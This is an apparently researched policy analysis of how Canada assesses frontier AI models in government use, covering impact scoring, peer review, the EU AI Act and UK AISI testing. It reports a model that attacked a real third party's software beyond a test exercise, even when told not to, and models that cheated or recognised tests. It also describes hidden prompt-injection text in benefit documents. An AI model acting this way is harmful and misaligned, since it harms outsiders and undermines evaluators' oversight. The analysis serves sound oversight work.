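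GCtranslate, an AI-assisted translation tool, has this clearance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* (May 2026) makes it the default for routine internal translation. Institutions must confirm that they have adopted the tool within 90 days of receiving it. A chief information officer who cannot comply, for instance because of an existing contract, must tell the Secretariat within the same period. A professional translator must review high-impact translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. The Secretariat will reassess the notice within two years.

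A client's medical letter, translated for an officer deciding on a benefit, is neither public nor meant for a minister. It may not count as routine internal translation either. The notice does not address this case, although a mistranslated diagnosis could cause the client to lose the benefit. Under the scope guide, this use probably requires an AIA, but an officer who reads only the notice would not learn that.

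The GCtranslate notice shows that the government can examine a shared tool before adopting it. The Secretariat issued the notice after a review of the tool's capabilities and its fit with federal security and privacy standards. This single, central review covered every institution, which is sensible for questions whose answers do not depend on the programme. It did not assess who could be harmed by each use.

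### The federal AI register

In November 2025 the government published its first AI register, the best available evidence of how much federal AI might need an AIA. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. The numbers of systems below, apart from Microsoft's 46, are calculated from the percentages in that paper.

| Feature of the system | Share of entries | Number of systems |
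|---|---|---|
| Intended for government employees | 86.3% | About 353 |
| Developed in-house | 43.3% | About 177 |
| Developed by an outside vendor | 38.1% | About 156 |
| Vendor named as Microsoft | 11% | 46 |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% | About 88 |
| No details on data | 24.4% | About 100 |
| In development | 44% | About 180 |
| In production | 39% | About 160 |

Departments most often reported language processing, large language models and generative AI as technical capabilities. Microsoft has 46 entries, roughly three in ten of the vendor-built systems. This share understates its presence, because a single entry can represent a tool provided to thousands of staff.

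The register is a partial list. Its publishers call it a minimum viable product and assembled it from existing AIAs, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks national AI policies. It has entries for 42 institutions, while the Directive covers about 97, so at least 55 of those have no entry, though some may have no AI to report. Das and colleagues also found no entry for Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool, at least under that name.

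### Why so few AIAs

Few AIAs have been published. There were only two in October 2021 (Reevely, 2021, *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*). Bitar and colleagues counted five in 2022, and Kaye found 22 in spring 2024. Departments have since added others, including one for facial recognition in the passport programme, which the Government of Canada lists as released in August 2025. If departments have kept up the 2022 to 2024 pace of about eight or nine a year, the total would now be around 45.

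Even 45 looks like widespread neglect when 409 systems are registered. Das and colleagues saw a gap between the formal requirement and what the register documents. They also cite a Western University project which found that 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment. That is about 12 tools, fewer than Kaye's 22, so the project must have missed some AIAs or used a different set of tools.

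Most of the gap between the number of systems and the number of AIAs has legitimate explanations. About 180 systems are still in development and do not need a published AIA until launch. Some systems belong to bodies outside the Directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, which has a tool for detecting fraudulent transactions. Others have no client, such as the software that looks for oil spills in environmental data. Some may also predate April 2020.

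The 86% of systems intended for employees may still need assessment. The register counts an officer's tool as internal, but the Directive covers it if the officer uses it to decide a client's case. For example, Employment and Social Development Canada's model for sorting Employment Insurance work is a staff tool and has an AIA. The same department has registered a system that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. This closely resembles the Secretariat's example of a summary that falls within the Directive's scope.

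Personal information is a better guide to which systems need an AIA, since a decision about an individual nearly always involves some. About 88 systems use it. If these reach production at the same rate as the rest, about 34 are in use. That rises to about 73 if all the systems with no details on their data also use personal information. Both figures are rough, because clients can be businesses and a system can use personal information without affecting anyone's rights. Still, the number of systems that need an AIA now is probably in the dozens, which is much closer to the number of AIAs published.

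Only about 160 registered systems of any kind were in production in November 2025. This casts doubt on the claim, in a summary of the *Hill Times* analysis, that hundreds of systems still needed an AIA by June 2026. The claim could be right if it included systems in development, or many that the register had missed.

None of this shows that departments are complying. Checking would require applying the five elements to every system in production and then looking for its AIA. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include a system's users, vendor, data and stage of development, but not whether the department considers the Directive applicable or why. Adding a field for this would let outsiders challenge a doubtful exemption.

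In 2022, Bitar and colleagues also tried to explain why there were so few AIAs. They had five, while Shared Services Canada had found more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20. They pointed to the April 2020 cut-off and to the pandemic, which had drawn staff away, but they thought many institutions might also not have heard of the Directive or known what it covered. The rate of AIAs later rose, as they had expected.

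### The internal review of 2021

Critics who call the Directive too narrow are often thinking of an older version. Reevely's article, published in The Logic on 26 October 2021, described an unpublished internal review that the outlet had obtained through an access-to-information request. The review began in October 2020, and its 12-page working draft was dated 30 March, so the draft is from 2021.

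The reviewers warned that the Directive's limits could damage public trust. It applied only to decisions about members of the public, so it left out hiring, promotion and performance reviews, even though the defence department had used two AI services to find job applicants. It did not explicitly require departments to test models for bias. It also did not cover tools that informed a decision without making one. The reviewers gave the example of Clearview AI's face-matching product, which Canadian police had used until the public found out.

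The Secretariat has since dealt with much of this. Bitar and colleagues repeated the warning about public trust in almost the same words, and the 2023 amendments extended the rules to internal services and added tests for model bias. The scope guide now lists facial recognition that picks people out for extra scrutiny as within scope. The draft is therefore good evidence that officials saw the gaps early, but it is not a reliable guide to the present rules.

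A criticism in the article that has held up better came from Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. She told Reevely that the reviewers had examined the Directive's wording but not how it worked in practice, and asked whether anyone was using it. The register makes that question easier to raise, but it does not show whether anyone is.

### Whether the trigger should be wider

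The strongest reason to widen the trigger is that software can do harm without being involved in an administrative decision. A model that omits a study from a policy briefing could affect more people than one that mishandles a single permit, yet the Directive doesn't cover research or policy drafting. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, which works on AI governance and safety, argues more broadly that there are critical gaps in how federal institutions oversee advanced AI. It wants continuous monitoring, more human oversight, safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power, and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

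Requiring an assessment only when a particular use begins also wastes the influence a buyer has before signing. By the time an officer starts using the model to summarise clients' files, the contract may have years left to run on terms written without an AIA in mind.

The main argument against assessing every system in the register is the workload. With 106 questions per AIA, teams would have to write more than 43,000 answers, in addition to legal consultations and privacy reviews. Many of the questions would be pointless for a spam filter or a tool that transcribes meetings. Teams would start copying answers from one form to the next, and the few assessments that mattered would be harder to find.

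The Secretariat has already had trouble keeping up. According to Bitar and colleagues, the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to complete, though the Directive then required a new review every six months. The policy team often had one or two reviews under way, which left it less time to explain the rules to departments. The longer interval since 2023 has eased that problem, but hundreds of extra AIAs would again leave the team short of time, and would put the same pressure on peer reviewers.

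The workload argument is convincing against requiring a full AIA for every office tool, but much less so against a short check at the time of purchase, such as the screening step in Australia's assessment tool. Canadian departments already have to adjust settings before they enable Copilot and send the Secretariat a confirmation when they adopt GCtranslate. The Secretariat could use the same process to ask whether officers may use a tool on clients' files and, if so, which assistant deputy minister will complete the AIA. A department could still answer no and fail to notice officers using the tool on those files anyway, so the answer would be worth little without usage logs or spot checks.

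## Whether a general-purpose model can be given a risk level

Suppose a department discovers that officers are using a chat product on clients' files, and completes an AIA. The assessment is worth doing only if the impact level reflects the risk, which is the second premise of the argument. With a frontier model, the risk comes partly from the use and partly from the model, and the questionnaire covers the use far better than the model.

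Use risk depends on what the department does with the software. A claimant who loses a disability benefit because of a wrong summary may be unable to pay the rent, while a clumsy sentence in an internal email wastes a minute of a colleague's time. Model risk is present in every use of the model. The model may invent facts, follow instructions hidden in a document, or be able to help an intruder exploit software flaws. It may also make the same mistake in every department that uses it.

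A sound risk level would have to reflect both how likely the model is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarise benefit claims. An applicant could add a line of white text to a medical letter, telling the model to describe the claim as well supported. The model has the same weakness when it drafts emails, but the trick could win someone a benefit only when the model summarises claims.

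### One model scored for three uses

According to the Government of Canada's notes on the tool's code, every possible answer has a fixed weight. The instructions for the current questionnaire give the maximum points for each area but not these weights, though published AIAs show many of them. The example below takes weights from two AIAs that used version 0.10.0. One is Employment and Social Development Canada's, for Employment Insurance work. The other is Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, for an assistant that summarises overdue pay cases for the agents who resolve them.

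In the example, a department uses one hosted frontier model to draft internal emails, summarise benefit files for officers, and flag benefit claims for possible fraud. All the answers are assumptions. "Est." marks an estimated weight, used where neither AIA shows the actual one. Most of these estimates extend a pattern in the known weights. For instance, "little to no impact" earns one point and "moderate" earns two, so the estimate for "high" is three.

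| Assumed answers | Draft emails | Summarise benefit files | Flag possible fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | No, 0 | Yes, 3 | Yes, 3 |
| Particularly vulnerable clients | No, 0 | Yes, 3 | Yes, 3 |
| Type of decision | None, 0 (est.) | Social assistance, 1 | Social assistance, 1 |
| Degree of automation | Partial, 2 | Partial, 2 | Partial, 2 |
| Judgement or discretion | No, 0 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 |
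| Reversibility and duration of effects | Reversible and brief, 2 | Likely reversible and brief, 3 | Likely reversible, lasting months, 4 (est.) |
| Five ratings of effects | All little, 5 | Two moderate, three little, 7 | Three high, one moderate, one little, 12 (est.) |
| Personal information used in a decision about that person | No, 0 | Yes, 6 | Yes, 6 |
| Security classification | None, 0 (est.) | Protected B, 3 | Protected B, 3 |
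| Several data sources | No, 0 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 |
| Connection to other IT systems | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 |
| Who collected the training data | Vendor, 4 (est.) | Vendor, 4 (est.) | Vendor, 4 (est.) |
| Who controls and collected the input data | Government, 2 | Government, 2 | Government, 2 |
| Unstructured data | Text, 2 | Text and scanned images, 6 | Text and scanned images, 6 |
| **Raw score** | **21** | **52** | **58** |
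| **Share of today's 169-point maximum** | **12%** | **31%** | **34%** |
| **Level** | **I** | **II** | **II** |

The old version may have had a different maximum score. That maximum was probably between about 120 and 180, because the two published results rated a score of 30 as level I and a score of 46 as level II. All three uses keep the same level for any maximum in that range.

Uses involving emails and benefit files get different risk levels, as they should. The answers about data account for 17 of the 31 points between them. Flagging fraud scores only six points more than summarising, although wrongly flagging someone can do serious harm, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

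Summarising only narrowly reaches level II. If the department answers that a summary requires no judgement, that the programme is not under intense scrutiny and that its clients are not particularly vulnerable, the score falls from 52 to 42. That is 24.9% of the current maximum, which puts the system at level I and removes the peer review requirement. A department that has earned the 15% discount for mitigation needs to change only one of these answers. Without the three points for vulnerable clients, its score after the discount would be 41.65, which is also level I.

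The example leaves out the questions on whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain, because both departments answered no and their AIAs don't show how many points a yes would add. But even if each use received all 15 points now available for the algorithm, the scores would be 36, 67 and 73, and each use would stay at the same level. Those points would change the level only in a borderline case, such as the 42-point version of the summaries.

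Level III is hard to reach. Even if the fraud tool had a "very high" impact on rights, equality, health and economic interests, its effects were irreversible and permanent, and the algorithm got all 15 points, the score would be 82, or 49%, which is still level II. Answers to questions missing from the example, such as a newer one on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, could raise the score past the threshold of about 86. The Government of Canada lists an AIA for a comparable tool, which helps select employers of temporary foreign workers for inspection.

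### Whether two teams would give the same answers

A few answers can change the risk level, so it matters whether different teams would answer the same way. The two published AIAs suggest they might not. On the same question in the same version of the tool, Employment and Social Development Canada did not consider people on unemployment benefits particularly vulnerable, while Public Services and Procurement Canada gave its own clients, federal employees with pay problems, three points for vulnerability. The spring 2025 wording replaces this question with one about whether the programme serves "equity denied groups", which is somewhat more concrete.

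The pay assistant's AIA also shows how a team can misread a question. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because the tool would spare pay agents dull work and reduce their stress, so a benefit to its own staff added risk points. It rated the effect on economic interests as little to none, although the cases concern people's pay. It also said the algorithm was not difficult to explain and compared it to a recipe. That answer is doubtful if a large language model writes the summaries.

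The assistant was using synthetic records, made to resemble real ones, when the department first assessed it. A later *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from Public Services and Procurement Canada covers the same assistant with production data. The raw score was 54 both times and the level stayed at II. The first team had already answered yes to using personal information, so the move to real employees' records added nothing to the score. This may be reasonable for a design-stage assessment under the AIA's rules, but anyone who compared only the scores would miss the project's most important change.

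No published experiment appears to have had several teams independently complete the same AIA and compared their levels. The closest is a March 2023 classroom exercise described in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), in which 38 students worked in teams of three or four. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative. Each team completed one of three questionnaires: Canada's AIA (also version 0.10.0), one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chat agent, and the other half assessed an agent that had the same abilities but would be used by a company for job interviews.

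The students found all three questionnaires a poor fit for the general-purpose agent. Those who used Canada's were especially likely to complain, probably because it required them to state an end use. One student wrote that it seemed meant for someone both building a model and applying it to a particular field. Some were also unsure how their answers produced the score.

The study provides some evidence that the wording of a questionnaire affects which risks people notice. Microsoft's form prompted students to consider stereotyping, and five of those who used it listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards. No one who used the other forms did. Half of all the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent. Johnson and Heidari did not run significance tests or measure agreement between teams, and students lack a benefits manager's knowledge of the programme. Still,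 if people tend to find the risks that a form mentions, they will probably overlook many of those it leaves out.

According to section headings in the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025), a think tank's report on assessment practice, many organisations struggle to get the information they need from outside model developers. Some organisations use one assessment for several comparable uses, but it is unclear which uses count as comparable. In the three-use example, a department that filed one AIA for the whole chat product would have to choose between answers that score 21 points and answers that score 58.

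### Questions that do not fit, and risks that no question covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 wording includes many questions that a buyer of a frontier model could answer only by guessing or by narrowing the assessment to one use:

| Subject of the question | Difficulty for the buyer |
|---|---|
| How the department will confine the system to the client needs it has identified | Staff with a general licence keep finding new uses |
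| Which administrative decision the system supports | There may be none, or dozens |
| What proportion of clients the system will be applied to | Each use has its own clients; the form does offer "unknown" |
| Whether the training and testing data represent the clients | The vendor chose the training data for other purposes and may not disclose them |
| Whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination | The buyer can test outputs but usually cannot inspect the data |
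| Whether any variables stand in for protected characteristics | A model that reads free text has no fixed list of variables, and a name or a turn of phrase could reveal someone's origin |
| Whether the system's rules are directly relevant to the decision | The model's behaviour comes from learned numbers, not written rules |
| Whether the team will regularly retrain the model | The vendor normally decides this |

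If the department completes a separate AIA for each use, the questions about purpose become manageable, but it still can't answer the questions about training data, because that information is unavailable whatever the use.

The questionnaire has no question on how often the model invents facts. It covers the accuracy of personal information entered into the system and whether the department monitors changes in performance, but a model can write a false summary of an accurate file. The invented job duties in Kémy Adé's refusal show how much such an error can matter.

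There is also no question about hidden instructions in documents. The closest is a yes-or-no question on whether the system is at heightened risk of exploitation by malicious actors, with fraud as the example. A team could answer either way without testing the model or knowing that this kind of attack exists.

The AIA does not cover a model's dangerous abilities, so they have no effect on the score. If a model can find and exploit flaws in software, an employee or an intruder with access to a department's account may be able to use that ability, even if the department bought the model to write emails. Safety filters and access controls reduce this risk. The developer or a specialist laboratory could test for such abilities much better than a benefits office could.

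The assessment also has no question about how many other programmes depend on the same model. A team must state whether a non-automated alternative is available if the system is out of service for an extended period. This covers an outage in one programme, but not an outage in 30 programmes that all need extra staff on the same morning, or a model that keeps running but produces wrong results.

### The case for levels by use

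One could object that the AIA loses little by not assessing the model itself, since a single risk level for it would not be very informative. If the government rated a frontier model as high-impact because someone could use it to flag fraud, every office that wanted to transcribe meetings would face the same duties as a fraud unit. If it rated the model by its most common use, which is probably drafting, the fraud unit would face almost no duties. The US Department of Energy had this difficulty when it labelled Copilot.

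Defenders of the AIA can answer that the model itself needs no risk level if departments assess each use. A use assessment can also record safeguards that limit the damage an error does. Veterans Affairs Canada, for instance, has an AI tool that summarises applications for disability benefits. If the summary supports approval, an officer can approve the claim without a full manual review of the documents. Otherwise, the officer must review the entire file before deciding. A summary that omits helpful evidence therefore should not cause a refusal by itself. The safeguard may do less for a veteran whose claim is approved from the summary but whose full file would have supported a larger award.

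The Government of Canada's catalogue entry for that tool's AIA, published in February 2026, adds that each summary links to the source documents. The government also lists an AIA for AI-generated summaries of employers' applications to hire foreign workers. Officers in that programme must independently examine all the relevant information before making any decision, favourable or not.

These two tools do nearly the same job, but officers may rely on one more than on the other. A rating of the underlying model could not reflect that difference, and the AIA's score would barely reflect it, because both tools count as partial automation, which scored two points in version 0.10.0. The difference appears only in the written description of the system's role, so the use assessment collects the right information, but that information has little effect on the level.

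The argument for assigning risk levels by use is persuasive for harms that stay within one programme. Departments must still notice each use, which is far from certain under a general licence. The argument is much weaker where uses depend on each other.

### When many low-level uses fail together

Suppose that 40 federal programmes use AI to summarise files, and that each has a one-in-50 chance each year of a serious fault that officers do not notice. These numbers are invented to illustrate why sharing a model matters. In both cases below, the expected number of affected programmes is 40 × 1/50 = 0.8 a year.

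If 40 programmes each have a one in 50 chance of failing in a given year, and they use separate models with independent faults, the chance that 10 or more fail in the same year is about one in 200 million. If they all use one model and every fault comes from it, the chance that all 40 fail together is one in 50. An assessor looking at any single programme would see the same risk in both cases, and 40 correct AIAs could all give level I or II.

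Real programmes would fall between these extremes. Departments give a model different instructions and files, so an error in reading French medical letters would not affect a programme that handles only English invoices. A fault in the model itself, or a bad update from the vendor, could still affect most programmes.

Simultaneous failures across departments do more harm than separate ones, even when the average number is the same. A department can usually borrow staff to rework one programme's files, but not when every other department needs them too, and appeal bodies would receive all the cases at once. The same person could also be refused by several offices. If the model reads someone's scanned letters badly, they might be refused a disability benefit, a housing supplement and a job, and each office might take the others' refusals as confirmation of its own.

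Researchers call this dependence on one algorithm a monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that employers can make worse hiring decisions as a group if they all use the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in experiments that when systems shared training data, the same people tended to get bad results from all of them. Their results for shared general-purpose models were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

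Those mixed results are a reason not to assume that programmes sharing a vendor will fail together. Sharing a model also lets specialists test it once for everybody, and a correction can reach every programme at the same time. Forty separate models would need 40 sets of tests, and small departments would probably skip most of them. The risk of shared failure does not prove that the government should avoid shared models, but someone has to assess its total dependence on them, and no single department's AIA can do this.

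The federal AI register names vendors, but this doesn't reliably show which systems share a model, since one vendor's products can run on different models and two vendors can build on the same one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could record the underlying model and version for each system. This would show where a fault could spread, though not how likely it is.

The second premise is therefore only partly true. An impact level can roughly reflect the risk of one use if the department answers the assessment carefully. It does not reflect the risk that the model itself adds to that use, and it cannot reflect the risk of many uses failing at once.

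### The European Union's two tracks

The EU's AI Act regulates models and uses separately. Developers of general-purpose models have duties however their customers use the models, and those who supply or use AI for listed high-risk purposes have further duties. The rights assessment under Article 27 is part of the rules on uses.

Since 2 August 2025, developers that place a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

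The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that threshold, so today's frontier models very probably exceed it. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, taking into account its abilities and number of users.

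Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused.

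The 10^25 threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing used in training, not the danger. A smaller model trained on a larger one's answers can acquire some of its abilities with far less computing. The threshold also does not distinguish between bidders for a government contract, since every frontier model is likely to be above it. The label determines the developer's obligations, but it does not help a department judge whether a model can summarise a benefit file.

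In the three-use example, the EU's rules on uses would probably separate summarising from fraud flagging more clearly than Canada's score does. Drafting emails is not high-risk. Summarising benefit files might be exempt from the high-risk category because it prepares for a human assessment, but not if the system profiles people. Flagging claimants for fraud would probably be high-risk, because it can lead the authority to reduce or reclaim a benefit and usually involves profiling.

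The Act partly covers shared failures. It defines systemic risk to include large effects on fundamental rights or society that can spread through products built on a model, and an error common to dozens of benefit programmes could fit that definition. However, developers are less likely to look for such an error because the code emphasises weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They also may not know which programmes depend on their models.

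The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them. The high-risk rules, by contrast, were postponed to December 2027, so they do not yet bind a benefits office that uses a general-purpose model to flag fraud.

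Canadian departments benefit only indirectly from the Act. They can read the public summary of a model's training content, and the model may be safer because its developer had to test it for the EU market. But the Act gives foreign governments no right to see the technical documentation, so a department that wants it has to ask the vendor.

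## Peer review and the testing of frontier models

The third premise is that outside reviewers can check the system. In Canada they do so through peer review, which starts at level II. Reviewers can learn a lot about how a department uses a model, but testing the model itself requires specialist staff and usually the developer's help.

### Who may review, and what they look at

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published its guide to peer review on 6 January 2025. The guide lists a 2020 report by University of Ottawa professors Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar as a key source. According to the university's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, there was no experience of such reviews when the Directive introduced them.

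A reviewer can come from a federal, provincial or municipal institution, a university, a civil society organisation, a vendor or another outside body. The department can also use an advisory board that the Secretariat designates. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience and must be able to get a security clearance. They must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include earlier work on the system, ties to the department and payment for the review. The department picks the reviewers and writes their terms of work.

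The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other. Independent review is harder to arrange when departments share products. Shared Services Canada reviewed the immigration department's visitor record tool, but it also bought the government's Microsoft licence and hosts CANChat. If it reviewed a department's use of either product, it would be judging something it had supplied. The Secretariat's guide advises against reviewers from a closely affiliated business line, which arguably rules out such a review.

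The guide gives reviewers 11 areas to assess: the AIA, compliance with the Directive, data quality, fairness, privacy, security, model development, risk management, governance, operational readiness and change management. Reviewers start with the AIA and compare its answers with the evidence to confirm the impact level. If the answers need correcting, the review should pause until the department has dealt with them. This checks the score, but systems that a department has wrongly placed at level I never undergo the review.

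Reviewers mostly read documents. They assess the department's evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs" and should have access to the model "where possible", so a reviewer could follow the guide without ever running the model. The suggested documents include source code, the system's architecture, the model's settings and the alternatives the department considered. The immigration department could supply all of these for decision trees it had built, but a department that rents a frontier model can supply only its own instructions to the model, its own test results and whatever the vendor discloses.

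### When the findings must appear

Before 2023, the Directive required peer review but did not require departments to publish the review or any information about it. Bitar and colleagues pointed this out in the third review, and found that the Directive also did not specify whether peer review should take place before or after launch. They considered the lack of publication a missed opportunity, since the project's own team writes the AIA and an outside opinion would let the public check it. Because reviewers might have to sign non-disclosure agreements to examine a vendor's code, Bitar and colleagues proposed publishing a plain-language summary as the minimum.

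The 2023 amendments included both changes, and departments must now publish the review or a summary before launch. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review, which should happen once there is a real system to assess but while the team can still fix what the reviewers find. The assistant deputy minister considers the report and the department's response before launch. The report should state which version of the model the reviewers examined, especially for a hosted model.

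A department that publishes only a summary of the peer review must justify this on grounds of security, privacy or intellectual property. The department writes the summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. Vendors of frontier models will often treat technical details as confidential, so the public may usually see only the department's account of a review of its own project.

The published reviews offer little guidance on frontier models. The Government of Canada's catalogue entry for the visitor record tool does not show whether Shared Services Canada's reviewers ran the software or relied on the immigration department's results. That review and the National Research Council's review of visa triage both covered software the department had built, so the reviewers could question the people who made it. Reviewers may not have that access when a model's developer is in another country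 and has other customers.

### What it takes to test a model

Several governments have set up institutes that test frontier models directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's technology ministry, is among the most active. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. AISI has tested models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and persuade people. It has also tried to break developers' safeguards. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

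AISI also examines how models behave when they have a task to do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods and applies them to four frontier models. A larger investigation followed in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies an incident in one of AISI's own tests and gives an idea of the resources needed.

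| | Federal peer review | AISI's October 2026 investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One use of a system | Conduct of several models |
| People | At least one expert, or two at level IV | Six named researchers, working closely with the developer |
| Time | One to three months suggested | About three months from incident to report |
| Access | Documents, and the model where possible | The models' full written reasoning, with cyber safety filters off |
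| Own tests | Not required | 100 simulated scenarios run on eight models, plus replays of the incident |

The two take about as long but involve very different amounts of testing. One of the eight models reached the final stage of an attack in 0.3% of runs, which implies roughly 300 or more runs of that model alone. Each run was a long, multi-step task that another model simulated and a third party, human or software, then had to read. Ordinary customers also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning or turn off its filters. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so even a national institute depends partly on the developers' goodwill.

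Computing power affects a test's results as well as its cost. AISI found that agents solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, so a test with a low limit can make a model look less capable than it is. Automatic scoring can overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so someone has to read at least some of the transcripts to check for it.

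### The July 2026 test

The incident took place during a routine security exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was testing what models could do with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise and tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person who had no part in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), the attack did no real-world harm.

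Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the episode in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. They asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation and, separately, let it continue the task. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 added pieces of evidence. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

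Assessments that rely on questions can miss what a model does in practice. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about an attack and then carry out the attack, so a buyer who had interviewed the model would have been reassured. Only watching the model at work exposed the problem, and the first sign came from network monitoring.

The wider test could also help a buyer compare products. Across the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. One of those two, Claude Opus 5.5, comes from the same developer as Mythos 5, so a vendor's general reputation would have been a poor guide to these differences.

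The low figures are hard to interpret, however. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may not match what it would do on a real network.

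All these tests were security exercises with filters off, so they don't show how a model would behave while summarising benefit files. They do show that a department should not attempt this kind of testing itself, because even a specialist institute lost control of an exercise. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### What Canada's institute does

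The Canadian government announced its own institute, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, in November 2024 and placed it in the federal industry department. The OECD lists the institute's main activities as evaluating advanced models, developing test methods and working with institutes abroad. The institute says it funds research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and carries out projects for the government, including joint testing with foreign counterparts. It also gives guidance to developers, users and the public.

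That description includes no testing for departments choosing a product. The closest example in the federal notices is the Secretariat's own review of GCtranslate. According to a ministerial briefing note on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's open-government site, the institute also aims more broadly to provide guidance and tools for policy priorities across government, which could include purchasing. The note also records a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on safety research and testing. Tests of Cohere's models would be directly useful to departments, but they would need careful handling because the institute's parent department also promotes Canadian industry.

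Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reported C$50 million for the institute's expansion, whose aims include transparent evaluations of models. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. They agreed to exchange information regularly on frontier models and evaluation methods, but according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they are still "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. The peer review guide doesn't require reviewers to ask the institute what it knows about a model. Adding that step would take little effort, although some findings may be too sensitive to share with an outside academic.

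The third premise therefore holds much better for the use of a model than for the model itself. But reviewers who see only a model's inputs and outputs can still answer several questions that matter more to a benefit claimant than whether the model can break into a network.

### What reviewers can find out from the outside

A department has thousands of its own closed files with known outcomes, which no AI laboratory has. Reviewers can run them through the product and count the mistakes. Unlike public benchmark questions, these files are unlikely to be in the model's training data. They are also ordinary work, so they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

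Suppose a department wants to use a hosted model to summarise benefit claims for officers. A sound test could go as follows:

1. Before anyone sees a summary, the department and the reviewers define a material error, such as a missing, invented or distorted fact that could change the decision. They also agree on the highest error rate they would accept.
2. The reviewers draw closed files at random, with equal numbers in English and French. If the project team chose the files, it could pick easy ones.
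3. Staff run every file through the product with the version, instructions and settings that officers will use.
4. Two officers independently compare each summary with the full file, and a third settles disagreements. Some of the summaries should be ones that officers wrote, unmarked, to show how often people make the same errors.
5. The reviewers re-mark a random share of the summaries and publish the number of files, the errors of each kind and the model version.

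The number of files depends on the smallest difference that the department wants to be able to detect. Say that 5% of English summaries contain a material error, and the department wants to know if the French rate is twice as high. With the usual conventions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number needed in each language is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

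Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.10. This gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 = 431.2, so the test needs 432 files in each language. Smaller gaps need far more:

| English error rate | French error rate | Files in each language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 864 |
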